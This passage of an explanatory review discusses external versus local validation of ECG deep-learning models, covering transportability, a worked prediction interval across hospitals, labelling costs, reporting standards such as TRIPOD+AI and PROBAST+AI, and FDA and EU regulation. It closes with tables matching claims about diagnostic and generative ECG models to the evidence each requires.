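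*A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* reports results from more places for another atrial fibrillation model, using six datasets that were not used to train it. Specificity was at least 90% on all six, but PPV ranged from 85% on the Shandong data to 49% on MIT-BIH, partly because atrial fibrillation is more common in some datasets than in others. On the MIMIC-IV data from Boston, the AUROC was 0.966 (95% confidence interval 0.965 to 0.967). The interval is narrow because the dataset is large, but it covers only chance variation within Boston and can't show how much the score would change at another hospital.

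### Reproducibility and transportability

According to *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies of clinical prediction models* (Debray et al., 2015), a good score in external validation shows that a model's performance is reproducible if the new patients closely resemble the original ones, and transportable if they differ substantially.

They therefore recommend measuring how similar the patients are before interpreting the score. One way is to train a second model to predict which dataset a patient comes from. If it does no better than guessing, the score measures reproducibility. Another is to compare the average and spread of the risks that the original model predicts in each dataset.

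Leinonen and colleagues did a similar analysis of their five ECG sources. A network given the ECG, age and sex identified the correct source for 97% of recordings, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source. Given only the diagnoses, the network was correct for 62.5%. A test between these sources clearly assesses transportability. But much of the 97% accuracy may come from traces of the recording machines, which need not make diagnosis harder, so a test between easily distinguished datasets isn't necessarily demanding.

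CardioLoom's results show why the distinction is useful. The model did almost as well at the affiliated hospital in Xiamen as at its home hospital in Shanghai, but much worse on PTB-XL, a European dataset. The Xiamen result is external validation, but on its own it could badly mislead readers about how well the model works in Europe.

Some parts of a model can also transfer better than others. *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification* treats the ECG measurements and the threshold chosen at the source as separate things to test. For atrial fibrillation on PTB-XL, CardioLoom's ranking transferred well but its threshold did not.

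### Should local testing replace external validation?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model can be "validated" once and for all, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. A model that passed validation in Boston in 2019 may fail in Berlin, or in Boston a few years later.

This is a strong argument against treating validation as a certificate, but it also gives a reason to run more external tests. If performance varies, several tests can show by how much. Suppose a model has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.86 at five hospitals. The mean $\bar a$ is 0.92 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.041. With $n=5$, a 95% prediction interval for the next hospital is

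$$\bar a \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n} = 0.92 \pm 2.78\cdot 0.041\cdot 1.10$$

This range runs from about 0.80 to 1, the maximum. It assumes that the next hospital resembles the first five and ignores the uncertainty in each hospital's score. Even so, reporting it is much less misleading than reporting only the average of 0.92.

Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nature Medicine* that external validation "should be replaced with recurring local validation", because good results at other hospitals can't guarantee that a model will work on a hospital's own patients. They say each hospital should test the model on local data before using it and then keep testing it, as software companies do with their products.

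A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to test it locally, because the performance gaps between datasets are too large and uneven to predict a local result from PTB-XL. Repeating the tests would also catch changes that a single study can't, such as new ECG machines or a gradual change in patients.

But local testing can't do everything that external validation does, because it needs many labelled recordings. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 cases. If 3% of recordings show the condition, it has to label about 4,600 recordings to find them. A large hospital could label enough recordings for atrial fibrillation, but a small one could hardly do so for rare conditions.

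Local labels can also be wrong. The easiest to obtain come from the hospital's ECG machines, and Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz cite a 2025 study in which 39% of automatic interpretations contained errors. Annotators also have local habits, such as leaving slow heartbeats uncoded. Comparing results from several hospitals makes these habits easier to notice.

It makes sense for hospitals to use external validation to choose which models to test locally and to learn where those models fail, and then to use local validation to decide whether to adopt one. Researchers who claim that their training method produces models that generalise also need external tests, because no amount of testing at one hospital can support that claim.

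### Reporting standards and regulators

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe how the development and test data differ in setting, patients, predictors and outcomes. They should also report performance with confidence intervals and give information on the study protocol and on access to data and code. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a study with just an internal test can follow it completely, as long as the researchers state that the test was internal.

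PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased. It covers the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For a test on PTB-XL, the outcome section would probably raise the most questions, because the labels depend on keywords, likelihood cutoffs and label maps.

Medical-device regulators assess a particular product for its intended use, so a good score on a public dataset is not enough. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published shared principles for machine learning in medical devices. The agencies ask developers to keep training and test data independent, and to consider patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence. By that standard, developers need to do more than remove duplicate patients if the same hospital supplied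 both datasets. The agencies also ask developers to monitor models after deployment.

Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to a model, including how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. An external test of the original version is then only indirect evidence about whether the updated version generalises.

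In the European Union, manufacturers must evaluate medical devices clinically and keep collecting evidence after the devices reach the market. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, also requires the data for high-risk systems to take account of the geographical setting where people will use the systems. Its high-risk rules did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

### Which evidence does each claim need?

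For diagnostic models, the claims below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to support. All the external tests assume that the tester has checked for overlap.

| Claim about a diagnostic model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It learned more than its training examples | A test on held-out patients from the source dataset |
| It is a good starting point for another hospital | Fine-tuning on that hospital's data, compared with a network with random weights |
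| It ranks patients well at another hospital | A frozen test with AUROC and a confidence interval for each condition |
| It makes good decisions there without adjustment | The same test with source thresholds, reporting sensitivity, specificity and calibration on all eligible patients |
| It copes with reports in another language, if it reads text | A frozen test with the same recordings and reports in both languages |
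| It generalises to hospitals of a certain kind | Frozen tests at several such hospitals, with the range of results |
| It is ready for use at a particular hospital | A test on recent local recordings with carefully checked labels, repeated after changes in equipment, patients or software |
| It improves care | A trial that compares decisions or patient outcomes with and without the model |

Generative models need different tests, because a realistic output can still be wrong:

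| Claim about a generative model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Its ECGs resemble those in another dataset | FID, precision and recall on samples of equal size, with a comparison between two sets of real recordings |
| Its ECGs show the requested heart rate and diagnosis | Direct measurement of the rate, and blinded review by cardiologists or an independent signal-only classifier, for each condition |
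| It follows prompts in another language | Paired prompts with the same meaning and the same random noise, judged without a text-based score |
| Its ECGs still resemble the individual patient's | A comparison with other real recordings from the same patient and from similar patients in the target dataset |
| Its written reports are correct at another hospital | A frozen test of the diagnoses in each report, plus clinicians who review generated and real reports without knowing which is which |
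| Its synthetic ECGs improve other models | Classifiers trained with and without them, tested on real recordings from a hospital that neither the generator nor the classifiers learned from |
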